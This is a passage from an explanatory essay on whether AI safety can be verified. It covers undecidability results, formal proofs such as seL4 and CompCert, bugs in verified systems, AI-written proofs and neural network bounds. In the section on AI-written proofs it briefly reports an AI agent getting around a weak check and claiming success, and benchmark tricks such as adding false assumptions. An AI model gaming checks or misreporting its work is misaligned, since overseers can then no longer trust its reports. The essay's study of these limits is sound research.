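Since F is consistent, the program never touches the diary. But proving this within F would also prove within F that F is consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that any fixed framework will fail to certify some safe systems. He is right, but a builder can choose a design that doesn't contain this loop.

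Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts, leaving more symbols than any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had identified them only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, confirming that the 1989 record of 4,098 symbols was the maximum. So individual cases of an undecidable problem can be solved, but this one took decades, and five-state machines are far simpler than any useful AI.

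### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

Suppose that Ana receives this program from a stranger:

```
n = 4
while sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
overwrite_diary()
```

The program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and overwrites the diary if it finds one. Under Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742, no such number exists. A verifier that had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" would have to settle the conjecture, but if it may also answer "unknown", it doesn't have to, and Ana can reject any program that gets that answer.

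None of the three verifiers below ever passes a program that overwrites the diary.

| Program | Refuse everything | Look for file-writing commands | Simulate the program and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints "hello" and stops | Refuse | Pass | Pass |
| Counts upwards forever | Refuse | Pass | Never answers |
| Overwrites the diary at once | Refuse | Unknown | Refuse |
| Searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | Refuse | Unknown | Answers only if the search ends |

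The other two verifiers are useful because they pass some programs, unlike the one that refuses everything. A programmer can also change a program so that it passes. If the search stopped harmlessly at one million, for example, a simulation would quickly show that the program is harmless, since every even number from 4 up to that limit is a sum of two primes.

The harm theorem therefore rules out a test that covers all programs, always answers and is always right. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, even in the best case, people will have to accept a small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound verifier errs only by rejecting some harmless programs.

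Every sound method of certifying safety misses some harmless programs, however long it runs. If a program does harm, a long enough simulation will reveal it, because the harm comes after a finite number of steps. No matching method can confirm every harmless program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives the standard definitions behind this. A set is recursively enumerable if some machine halts exactly on its members, and decidable exactly when both it and its complement are recursively enumerable. The harmful programs are recursively enumerable. If the harmless ones were too, harm would be decidable, and it isn't. A sound method must in fact miss infinitely many harmless programs, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add those by hand and it would miss none.

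How much this matters depends on which harmless programs a verifier rejects. Little is lost if it rejects only puzzles like the Goldbach search. But if it rejects every AI capable enough to be worth building, the builders have no useful AI they can run, even though the verifier is sound.

### Building from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test works for every AI system, and conclude that safety should come from the architecture. Their method starts with a finite set of models and operations proven to have the desired property. Developers combine these only in ways that preserve the property, so every system they build this way has it. The method can produce infinitely many such systems.

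For example, if two programs write only to Ana's notes folder, a program that runs one and then the other also writes only there. Other properties, such as harmlessness, can be lost when programs are combined. One program might copy Ana's passwords into her notes, and another might publish her notes on the web. Each could be harmless alone, but together they would publish her passwords. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding a useful property that still holds when the parts work together.

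Melo and colleagues then describe a class of systems for which a test can always give an answer and always be right. A simple neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always halts. If its input has exactly L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. A verifier can run the network on each one and apply a judge function, a program that returns true if the output is acceptable for that input. The table is based on a rate of a billion checks per second.

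| Input | L | Possible inputs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty on-off sensors | 20 | About 1 million | About a thousandth of a second |
| Five characters of text | 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 18 minutes |
| Ten characters of text | 80 | About 1.2 × 10^24 | About 38 million years |
| A black-and-white image, 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | About 10^236 | More than 10^219 years |

Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable number of steps, in contrast to 2^1,000,000. A billion computers working at the speed in the table could run 2^80 checks in about two weeks. But that many checks would cover only ten characters of text, and people give language models whole documents. Melo and colleagues also mention methods that need less computation, which divide the inputs into regions or filter the outputs while the system runs.

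Loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers set a maximum length. An agent runs the model inside another loop, in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. This loop may also never end, and a judge that assesses one output at a time doesn't assess the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that stops the agent, or designing the agent so that it always reaches a final state it cannot leave.

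Limiting the length of the input is as important as guaranteeing that the program halts, although the 2025 journal version of their paper, in *Scientific Reports*, is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. For example, a program could accept a number of any length, test Goldbach's conjecture up to that number, and overwrite the diary if it finds an exception. It would halt on every input, but deciding whether any input makes it do harm would still require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

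Melo and colleagues also warn that although their method makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, the answer may be no. The same construction could produce a provably misaligned system.

### All finite machines, or one

In principle, someone could decide whether any given real computer will halt, because its memory is finite. A computer with M bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will never halt. Melo and colleagues argue that this doesn't remove the problem, because the tester would need a much bigger computer, and testing that computer would need a bigger one still.

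Gumbau Mezquita makes a different argument against the appeal to finiteness, aimed explicitly at Melo and colleagues. His preprint, which may not have been peer reviewed, relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about finite structures. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as the cells of a memory and the order in which their contents change. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences (statements in a standard logical language) that are true in every finite structure.

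The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run from start to halt. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts. If the machine runs forever, the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

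Gumbau Mezquita takes this to mean that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He accepts that an exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed, finite structure. A developer with one design on known hardware needs only that answer. He wants the universal guarantee because a system that modifies itself could turn into any configuration, but that is a separate problem from checking a fixed design.

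Even when a guarantee has to cover machines of every size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence, not a proof of a particular one. The argument about Ana's program doesn't depend on the size of the disk, so it holds for disks of every size. CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs applies to safety properties too.

His objection about computational difficulty is more relevant to a fixed design. Checking one finite structure can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. He compares this to chess, which has about 10^44 positions, a finite number but far too many to search. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, on the standard but unproved assumption that such problems have no fast solution.

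Yet people can prove some things about chess without searching. A bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, because every move it can make keeps it on the same colour. That argument covers all 10^44 positions. Verifying large systems depends on finding arguments like this one, which show that no single step can break the property. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his worst-case result does not make every specification intractable. It is much less clear whether "this system will not harm people" can be proved this way.

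### Questions that a trusted system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

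The published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026), replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". The new names fit better. A system could help someone design a weapon without making a false claim, and one that sometimes gets a date wrong may be harmless.

The simplest form of their proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs halt, and always finishes its own work. They construct a program that consults A about itself:

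```
def contrary():
    if A(contrary) == "halts":
        while True:
            pass
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answers "halts", the program loops forever and A is wrong. If A answers "does not halt", the program returns 0 and A is wrong again. An accurate A must therefore abstain, and the program then halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that the program halts. They have solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A does not meet the definition of human-level reasoning.

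The published version extends the result to any non-trivial semantic property, including whether a program enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and doesn't itself enter such states. Retraining A to handle this program wouldn't help, because the retrained system would have its own contrary program.

The conflict remains under some relaxed definitions. Suppose A may give probabilities that need only be within 0.25 of the truth. If A always finishes, there is still a program on which it always abstains, even though that program provably halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent. A time limit doesn't remove the conflict either. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it won't halt within T steps, but an accurate A must itself run for almost T steps to confirm this.

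The conflict disappears if human-level reasoning means matching people on the problems they care about, not on every problem whose answer they can prove. Panigrahy and Sharan say that A could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. The conflict also disappears if people don't trust A, because they can then prove only that if A is accurate, the program halts, and A no longer does worse than they do when it gives no answer.

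Ana would fail the same test. If a program waited for her to say whether it would halt and then did the opposite, she could not answer correctly, although a friend who trusted her to stay silent could. The result comes from self-reference, not from a special weakness of machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior.

The proof has a narrow consequence for people who check designs. A sound verifier cannot pass every harmless program that consults the verifier and acts on its verdict, but its users can refuse all such programs. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that general-purpose systems might consult their verifiers in this way. If so, builders would have a reason to prevent a system from consulting its own verifier.

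### The wider case that AI is uncontrollable

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that no form of control can guarantee both safety and human authority. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy holds that people give up safety under explicit control and authority under delegated control.

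His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" An AI can obey this order only by disobeying, so it fails to follow the order whatever it does. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but safety doesn't require that. A lift that cannot obey "Disobey!" can still be guaranteed to stop when someone presses the emergency button, and a builder can write a specification for the button alone.

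He objects to delegated control because an AI that acted on what a wiser, idealised humanity would want might impose wishes that people alive today reject. This is a serious worry about which values to specify, but it doesn't show that a system cannot meet a specification.

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from control theory and other fields. He reasons that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem. The principle is valid, but he would have to show that building a safe AI requires solving one of these unsolvable problems. Building one does not require a general test for harm, because a builder needs only one design and a proof about that design.

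Two parts of his case still hold despite this reply. He quotes an argument that someone could take an AI with proven safety properties, remove them and distribute the altered copy, or independently build an AI that never had them. A proof about the original design prevents neither, so even perfect design analysis would not stop other people from building unsafe AI. He also maintains that partial safety is not enough where human extinction is possible. No proof meets that standard, because every proof depends on a trusted base that might be wrong. But the standard would forbid any system with even a remote chance of causing extinction, so people who accept some risk have to decide how much.

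In his own paper, Yampolskiy quotes the best answer to the claim that control is impossible, which comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that the claim covers every design anyone could think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy responds that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, and that computer scientists normally check this before they invest in a solution. He is right that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to switch on a superintelligence, since the lack of an impossibility proof is no evidence that a particular system is safe. But he also accepts that people can fully verify a tic-tac-toe program. Somewhere between that program and a superintelligence, proofs about particular designs may become too hard to find, and computability theory does not determine where.

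## Checking large programs against a specification

Engineers verify large programs by finding a fact that every step of the program preserves, so they don't have to follow the steps in order. The same method proves that a chess bishop never leaves its colour, because every diagonal move ends on a square of the colour it started from. The method has worked for an operating system kernel and a compiler, but both are small by commercial standards, and testers have found faults where several verified systems meet unverified code.

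### A fact that every step preserves

Suppose Ana wants her folder never to hold more than 100 notes. She first states the property precisely: if `used` is the number of notes in the folder, `used` must never exceed 100. She then models the design. Her model leaves out the names and text of the notes and keeps two numbers, `used` and `free`, where `free` is the number of places left. They start at 0 and 100, and two operations change them:

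```
save:    if free > 0:   used = used + 1   and   free = free - 1
delete:  if used > 0:   used = used - 1   and   free = free + 1
```

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every operation preserves, so it stays true however many operations the program carries out, and in whatever order. Ana can't prove that `save` preserves the statement "`used` is at most 100". If `used` were 100 and `free` were 5, the statement would be true, but `save` would raise `used` to 101. The program never reaches a state where `used` is 100 and `free` is 5, but Ana's statement doesn't exclude it.

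She needs a stronger statement: `used` and `free` add up to 100, and `free` is never negative. The proof has three cases.

- At the start, 0 + 100 = 100, and `free` is positive.
- `save` adds one to `used` and takes one from `free`, so the total is still 100. It does this only when `free` is at least 1, so `free` cannot become negative.
- `delete` takes one from `used` and adds one to `free`, so the total is still 100 and `free` only grows.

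Since `used` equals 100 minus `free`, and `free` is never negative, `used` never exceeds 100. The hard part is finding a statement strong enough that every case can be proved, while checking the cases is routine.

### From the model to the code

Real code has to store the notes somewhere. Suppose it has 100 numbered slots, each either full or empty. Checking every combination would mean checking 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion states per second, that would take about 40 trillion years, and one more slot would double the time. Engineers call this growth "state explosion". Automatic tools that search a program's states can skip many of them, but a phone's memory has billions of bits, and skipping states is of limited help at that scale.

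Ana's model has only 101 states because it records how many slots are full but not which ones. Leaving out detail like this is called abstraction. Her proof doesn't check even those 101 states one by one, and it would have the same three cases if the limit were a billion. But she can't prove anything about the detail she left out. For instance, she can't use the model to show that saving a new note leaves the old ones intact.

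The result about the model applies to the code only if the code refines the model, meaning that the model allows everything the code can do. To prove this, Ana relates the two by requiring that `used` equal the number of full slots and `free` the number of empty ones. She then shows that each operation in the code matches one in the model. Filling an empty slot matches `save`, and emptying a full slot matches `delete`.

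Suppose a programmer saves time by keeping a running count of the empty slots, and adds one to it whenever a user deletes a slot, even if that slot was already empty. After a user deletes an empty slot, the count might be 6 when only 5 slots are empty. No operation in the model matches that step, so the refinement proof fails at the faulty line. A tester who never deleted the same note twice would have missed the bug.

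For larger programs, engineers also divide the proof by function. They give each function a precondition, which must hold when it starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. When they verify code that calls the function, they can rely on these two conditions and ignore the function's own code. The work then grows roughly with the number of functions rather than the far larger number of paths through the whole program.

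Shared data makes this harder. If many functions can access a list, proving an invariant about it requires proving that none of them breaks the invariant, even those unrelated to the list. Separation logic, a proof method from around 2000, reduces this work by recording which part of the program owns which part of memory. A function that doesn't own the list cannot change it, so the proof about the list can ignore that function.

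### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported the first machine-checked proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a language close to the processor's own instructions.

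The team described the kernel at three levels. For example, the scheduler decides which program runs next. In the abstract specification, it picks any program that is ready to run, or none. In a more detailed version, which the team wrote as a working prototype, it searches queues in order of priority. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays. The team proved that the C code refines the detailed version and that the detailed version refines the abstract specification, so anything they prove about the kernel's behaviour in the abstract specification also holds for the C code, except for some security properties.

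The seL4 proof assumes that programs running on seL4 can do anything to the memory they can reach. It therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a program written by a superintelligence could not crash seL4.

The proof needed more than 150 invariants. A simple one is that if a permission to reply to a program exists, that program is waiting for a reply. In the first stage of refinement, proving invariants took 80 per cent of the effort, and matching the two levels took the rest.

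The proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries. It is 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, compares it to a stack of paper half a metre high. Ordinary use uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as testing for "no interrupt" by comparing with zero when the hardware signals it with 255.

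Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, start-up code, processor cache management and hardware were all correct. About 1,200 of the 8,700 lines of C are start-up code, so the proof covers some 7,500. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler, which was one of the largest. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, along with proofs about access control and information flow.

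### CompCert, and the cost of a larger program

The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed CompCert, a compiler for C. They proved that any compiled program it produces behaves as the source code allows. The compiler works in a series of translations, each with its own refinement proof. Leroy reported in 2009 that the development had about 42,000 lines in the proof system Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. At that time the proof didn't cover the first steps, which read the C text and simplify it, or the assembler and linker, which produce the final file.

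Both projects are small compared with the software that people now write with AI. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, reported that AI agents had ported its codebase of 535,496 lines in 11 days. That codebase is about 62 times the size of seL4. If the effort of proof grew in proportion to length, verifying Bun at seL4's rates would take the following amounts of work.

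| Basis for the rate | seL4, 8,700 lines | Bun, 535,496 lines |
|---|---|---|
| All proof work, including new tools | 20 person-years | About 1,230 person-years |
| Work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years | About 680 person-years |
| The team's estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 person-years | About 370 person-years |

This is only a rough guide, because length is a poor measure of how much the parts of a program affect one another. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined a few existing ones, re-verification took less than a week. Adding a new kind of permission, which amounted to less than 5 per cent of the code, took about a person-year of re-verification, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. In the worst case, a program 62 times as long has 62 times as many invariants and 62 times as many operations that might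 break each one, so it needs about 3,800 times as many checks. Dividing the program well avoids most of these checks.

Bun also lacks the advantages that seL4's designers gave themselves. They ran the kernel on one processor core, moved device drivers out of it, and avoided features of C that complicate proofs. Above all, they had a specification. Nobody has written one for everything Bun does, and writing it might be a large part of the work. But engineers might settle for a weaker property, such as the absence of memory errors, and prove it with much less work.

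### Where verified systems failed

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by generating random programs and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once. In CompCert they found such errors in the part that read and simplified the C text, which the proof did not then cover. CompCert could also produce an instruction with a number too large for its field, because its model of the processor left out the limit. The assembler rejected that instruction. They found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified translations after about six years of computer time, although other compilers had many bugs in the corresponding stages.

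In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found much the same pattern in programs that run on several computers at once. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved that the machines keep their copies of the data consistent. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, even though such protocols are notoriously difficult for programmers and had many bugs in the unverified systems examined for comparison.

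Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers had assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When it returned only part of the request, the server crashed. A client could also put a line break and a second command inside a key, and the server would run that command. Chapar's developers had assumed a reliable network but used one that can duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Nine of these eleven bugs made servers crash or hang.

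Two bugs were in what the developers had chosen to check. IronFleet removes duplicate requests, so that a client who accidentally sends a payment twice pays once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require duplicates to be removed. In Chapar, a check in an example program could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

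The other three were in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's tools stopped reading the verifier's report at a line that listed no errors and missed the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the tool therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. An incompatible library in the same package caused this crash.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to estimate bug rates reliably, and the search concentrated on the systems' own code, not on the operating system or the hardware. But the results show engineers where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. That boundary was typically only a few hundred lines long. The results are less reassuring for a system with an adversary, because random tests would seldom hit on a key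 with a command hidden in it, whereas an intelligent attacker would look for one.

### Can anyone prove that a program works?

Computer scientists disagreed about the value of such proofs long before seL4. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere, not simply because a proof exists. This process exposes mistakes. De Millo and his colleagues expected that proofs about programs would never earn the same trust, because they are long and dull, and nobody would discuss them or reuse them in other work.

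As the objection says, people don't read these proofs for pleasure. But a computer can check every step of a 200,000-line proof, and communities of mathematicians are less reliable than the objection suggests. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors.

Their argument is stronger when it concerns specifications, because a machine can't check whether a specification expresses what people want. IronFleet's developers disputed that their specification had a bug. They thought its central term, linearizability, didn't include removing duplicates, while Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect duplicates to be removed. Experts can settle such a disagreement only by reading the specification and arguing about it. This is easier when the specification is shorter than the code. seL4's abstract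 specification is a third of the length of its C code when both are written in the same notation.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A program can be an abstract object, like an algorithm on paper, or a set of instructions that causes a physical machine to behave in some way. People can prove things about the abstract object, but Fetzer argued that no proof can establish what a physical machine will do, because that depends on facts about the machine that people know only from experience.

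Many verification researchers responded angrily, partly because they had never claimed otherwise. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise suggested that verification resembles other applied mathematics. An engineer can prove that a bridge will stand if a model of steel is accurate, but needs tests to find out whether it is. On this view, Fetzer's distinction is sound, but the proof is still useful because it lets the engineer concentrate on testing the model.

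Since then, researchers have extended proofs closer to the hardware, so they rely on experience for less of the system. The original seL4 proof stopped at the C code, but some proofs from 2026 cover the finished file of machine instructions, using a detailed mathematical model of the processor. Fetzer's objection still applies to these proofs, because an error in that model can make a valid proof misleading.

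### Who verifies the verifier?

People who trust a program because a verifier passed it also need a reason to trust the verifier. A second verifier could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. Yampolskiy traces this regress through several authors, including Fetzer, and concludes that repeated checking can bring confidence closer to certainty but never reach it. Having a verifier check itself wouldn't help, because the error that makes it unreliable might also make it report that it is correct. The chain usually ends with a person, whom nobody can verify.

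Designers of proof systems respond by making the part that people have to trust very small. Finding a proof can require a huge program that relies on guesswork. Checking a finished proof is much simpler, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. In systems such as Coq and Lean, a small component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks every proof this way. A bug in the search program may keep it from finding a proof, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, can also write out its proofs so that a separate, simple program can recheck them.

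Two checkers written by different people are unlikely to share a mistake that makes both accept the same false proof. The checker is therefore one of the parts of the trusted base least likely to fail. Fonseca and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the bugs they found in verification tools were in the code around the prover, not in the part that reasons about proofs. This doesn't refute Yampolskiy, who denies only that people can be completely certain.

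A small checker is especially useful when the proof was written by an AI that people don't trust. They can accept the proof without believing anything the AI tells them, as long as they understand the theorem and the AI cannot tamper with the checker. However, a superintelligence might find a flaw in a checker that mathematicians have used for decades, which is a good reason to use several.

### Proofs written by AI

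Until recently, the main obstacle to verification was the labour of writing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that labour language models could do. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. The table gives the share of tasks the models solved in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic prover fills in many of the proof steps, while in Lean the model has to write more of them itself.

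| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Most of the tasks required a single function, and solutions typically had fewer than 100 lines. In a sample of the successful answers, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. On an older test, in which models only add the missing hints that let Dafny verify an existing program, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later.

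These were 2025 models working on exercises, and the step up to real systems at first looked large. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a typical theorem from the seL4 proof as an example of what language models could not yet prove. The models' attempts kept failing even after several rounds of error messages.

Two research projects that autumn got much further with the help of AI agents. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verified xv6, a small teaching version of Unix with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, which the seL4 team had avoided, and it was not designed to be verified. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof. The work took 102 days, including building the underlying framework, and uncovered 11 bugs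 in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

Part of their theorem limits what the system can show on the screen. After a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this part, because the theorem doesn't require the system to do anything. They also haven't proved that one program cannot leak data to another.

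They also proved that the kernel's invariants hold whatever program a user runs, by considering every instruction the program could execute. While writing the proof, they discovered that an ordinary program can put a processor core to sleep. This was harmless, because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but they had to weaken their invariant to allow for it.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Attackers often exploit mistakes in this kind of translation. One researcher supervised AI agents that wrote the engine and proved that it never crashes on any program. He sent about 180 messages over four weeks, 68 of which encouraged the agents to carry on. His most important intervention came on the fifth day, when he noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic. They then had to rework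 about 28,000 lines of proof.

The table compares these two projects with the older ones.

| System | Size | Effort | Inside the proof | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | About 20 person-years | The C code does what the specification requires | Compiler, assembly code, start-up code, caches, hardware |
| CompCert, 2009 | About 42,000 lines of Coq, mostly proof | About 3 person-years | Compiled code behaves as the source allows | Reading the C text, assembler, linker |
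| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents | The kernel keeps its invariants; certain commands print only permitted output | Guarantee of any output, leaks between programs, accuracy of the hardware model |
| SafeJIT, 2026 | About 6,500 lines of C | 29 days, one researcher with AI agents | The engine never crashes | Whether its answers are right, accuracy of the Linux and processor models |

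The two people who verified xv6 spent less than 0.6 person-years on it if both worked full time, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, estimates that the cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. Such comparisons are loose, because the projects proved different things and the new ones had better tools to start from. Outsiders also could not check the claims in Ebner's report, which an AI agent wrote, because his proofs were not yet public when it appeared. Even so, a single researcher with AI agents can now attempt in weeks what used to take a team years.

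Most of the remaining errors are in what people or agents ask the checker to prove. The software in *The Prover Is the Judge* included an encoder that was correct for only one choice of settings and a key-derivation step with its parts in the wrong order. Both had passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Bursuc and colleagues had to block similar tricks, such as adding a false assumption, which lets a prover accept any conclusion.

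Ebner's project shows how a mistake in the model of the machine can go unnoticed. A processor keeps copies of recent instructions, and unless a program clears them after writing new code, the processor may run the old ones. The engine asked Linux to clear them but didn't check whether the request had succeeded, so it would have carried on after a failure. The first model of the processor left these copies out, so the engine was provably safe in that model despite this bug. The agents had also assumed that Linux would place all memory below a certain address, which isn't true on every machine.

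Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems in minutes. Once the model of the machine was accurate, the old proofs failed, and the failures showed which code had to change. The agents that wrote the code had also written the model of the machine, and they made the same optimistic assumption in both. Human engineers make this mistake too, as Verdi's developers did about network requests. A second reviewer helps only if it doesn't share the author's mistaken assumptions.

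AI has sped up writing software even more than proving things about it. The agents in Sumner's report ported almost 49,000 lines a day, while Ebner's wrote and verified about 220. At Ebner's rate, writing and verifying Bun would take more than six years. More agents could shorten this considerably, because they can verify separate functions at the same time. In Ebner's second version, for a different processor, the agents finished most of the functions in three days once the specifications were ready. Working in parallel this way depends on dividing the program into functions that someone can specify, which nobody knows how to do for the weights of a neural network.

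## Verifying neural networks

Engineers could verify the code that runs a neural network with the methods that worked for seL4, because the code is short. But they would learn little about what the network does, since that depends on its weights, which come from training and follow no written specification. Other methods can prove things about the weights, but they have succeeded only with small networks and precisely stated questions. A general-purpose AI is a large network, and the questions about its safety have not been stated precisely.

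### What a proof about the code leaves open

This code runs a simple network:

```
def run(layers, x):
    for W, b in layers:
        x = relu(W @ x + b)
    return x
```

In each layer, a simple neural network multiplies the input by a table of weights, `W`, adds a list of numbers, `b`, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Language models need more kinds of step, but not much more code. llama2.c, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2023, runs one in about 700 lines of C, less than a tenth the length of seL4.

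An engineer could prove that the code does its arithmetic correctly for any weights. But the engineer couldn't use that proof to tell a network that gives pilots good advice from one that gives them bad advice, because both run on the same four lines and differ only in their weights. In Ana's program, line 5 contains the rule about slashes. If a network learned that rule from examples, the rule would probably be spread over many weights that also affect other things, and nobody could point to a line that contains it.

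Most neural network verifiers therefore take the weights as they are and check whether the network as a whole maps every input in a given range to an output in a permitted range.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a network compares two thermometers. It takes their readings, `x1` and `x2`, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and has two ReLU units, `a` and `b`:

```
a = relu(x1 - x2)
b = relu(x2 - x1)
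y = a + b
```

If the first reading is higher, `a` is the difference and `b` is zero. If the second is higher, `b` is the difference and `a` is zero. The output `y` is therefore the gap between the readings, which is at most 1. Suppose an alarm sounds when `y` is above 1.5, and the specification is that `y` never exceeds 1.5. Testing can't establish this for every pair of readings, because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1.

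Interval bound propagation computes a range for each quantity in turn. The difference `x1 - x2` ranges from −1, when the readings are 0 and 1, to 1, when they are 1 and 0. ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 1 for `a`. The range for `b` is the same, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the specification, because the method doesn't account for the fact that `a` and `b` can't both be large. A sound verifier therefore has to return "unknown".

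The verifier can recover this fact by considering two cases, according to which reading is higher.

| Quantity | All inputs | `x1` at least as high | `x2` higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x1 - x2` | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| `a` | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| `x2 - x1` | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| `b` | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| `y` | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The two cases cover every input, and `y` is at most 1 in both, so the specification holds. Deciding whether the first unit was on or off also determined the state of the second, because one difference is the negative of the other.

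The verifier could divide the inputs instead. Cutting each reading's range at 0.5 produces four squares, and plain interval bounds give at most 1 in each. For instance, where both readings are below 0.5, neither difference exceeds 0.5, so the sum is at most 1. This works well for a network with a handful of inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, halving every range would produce 2^784 pieces, as many as there are black-and-white images of that size, which is far too many to check.

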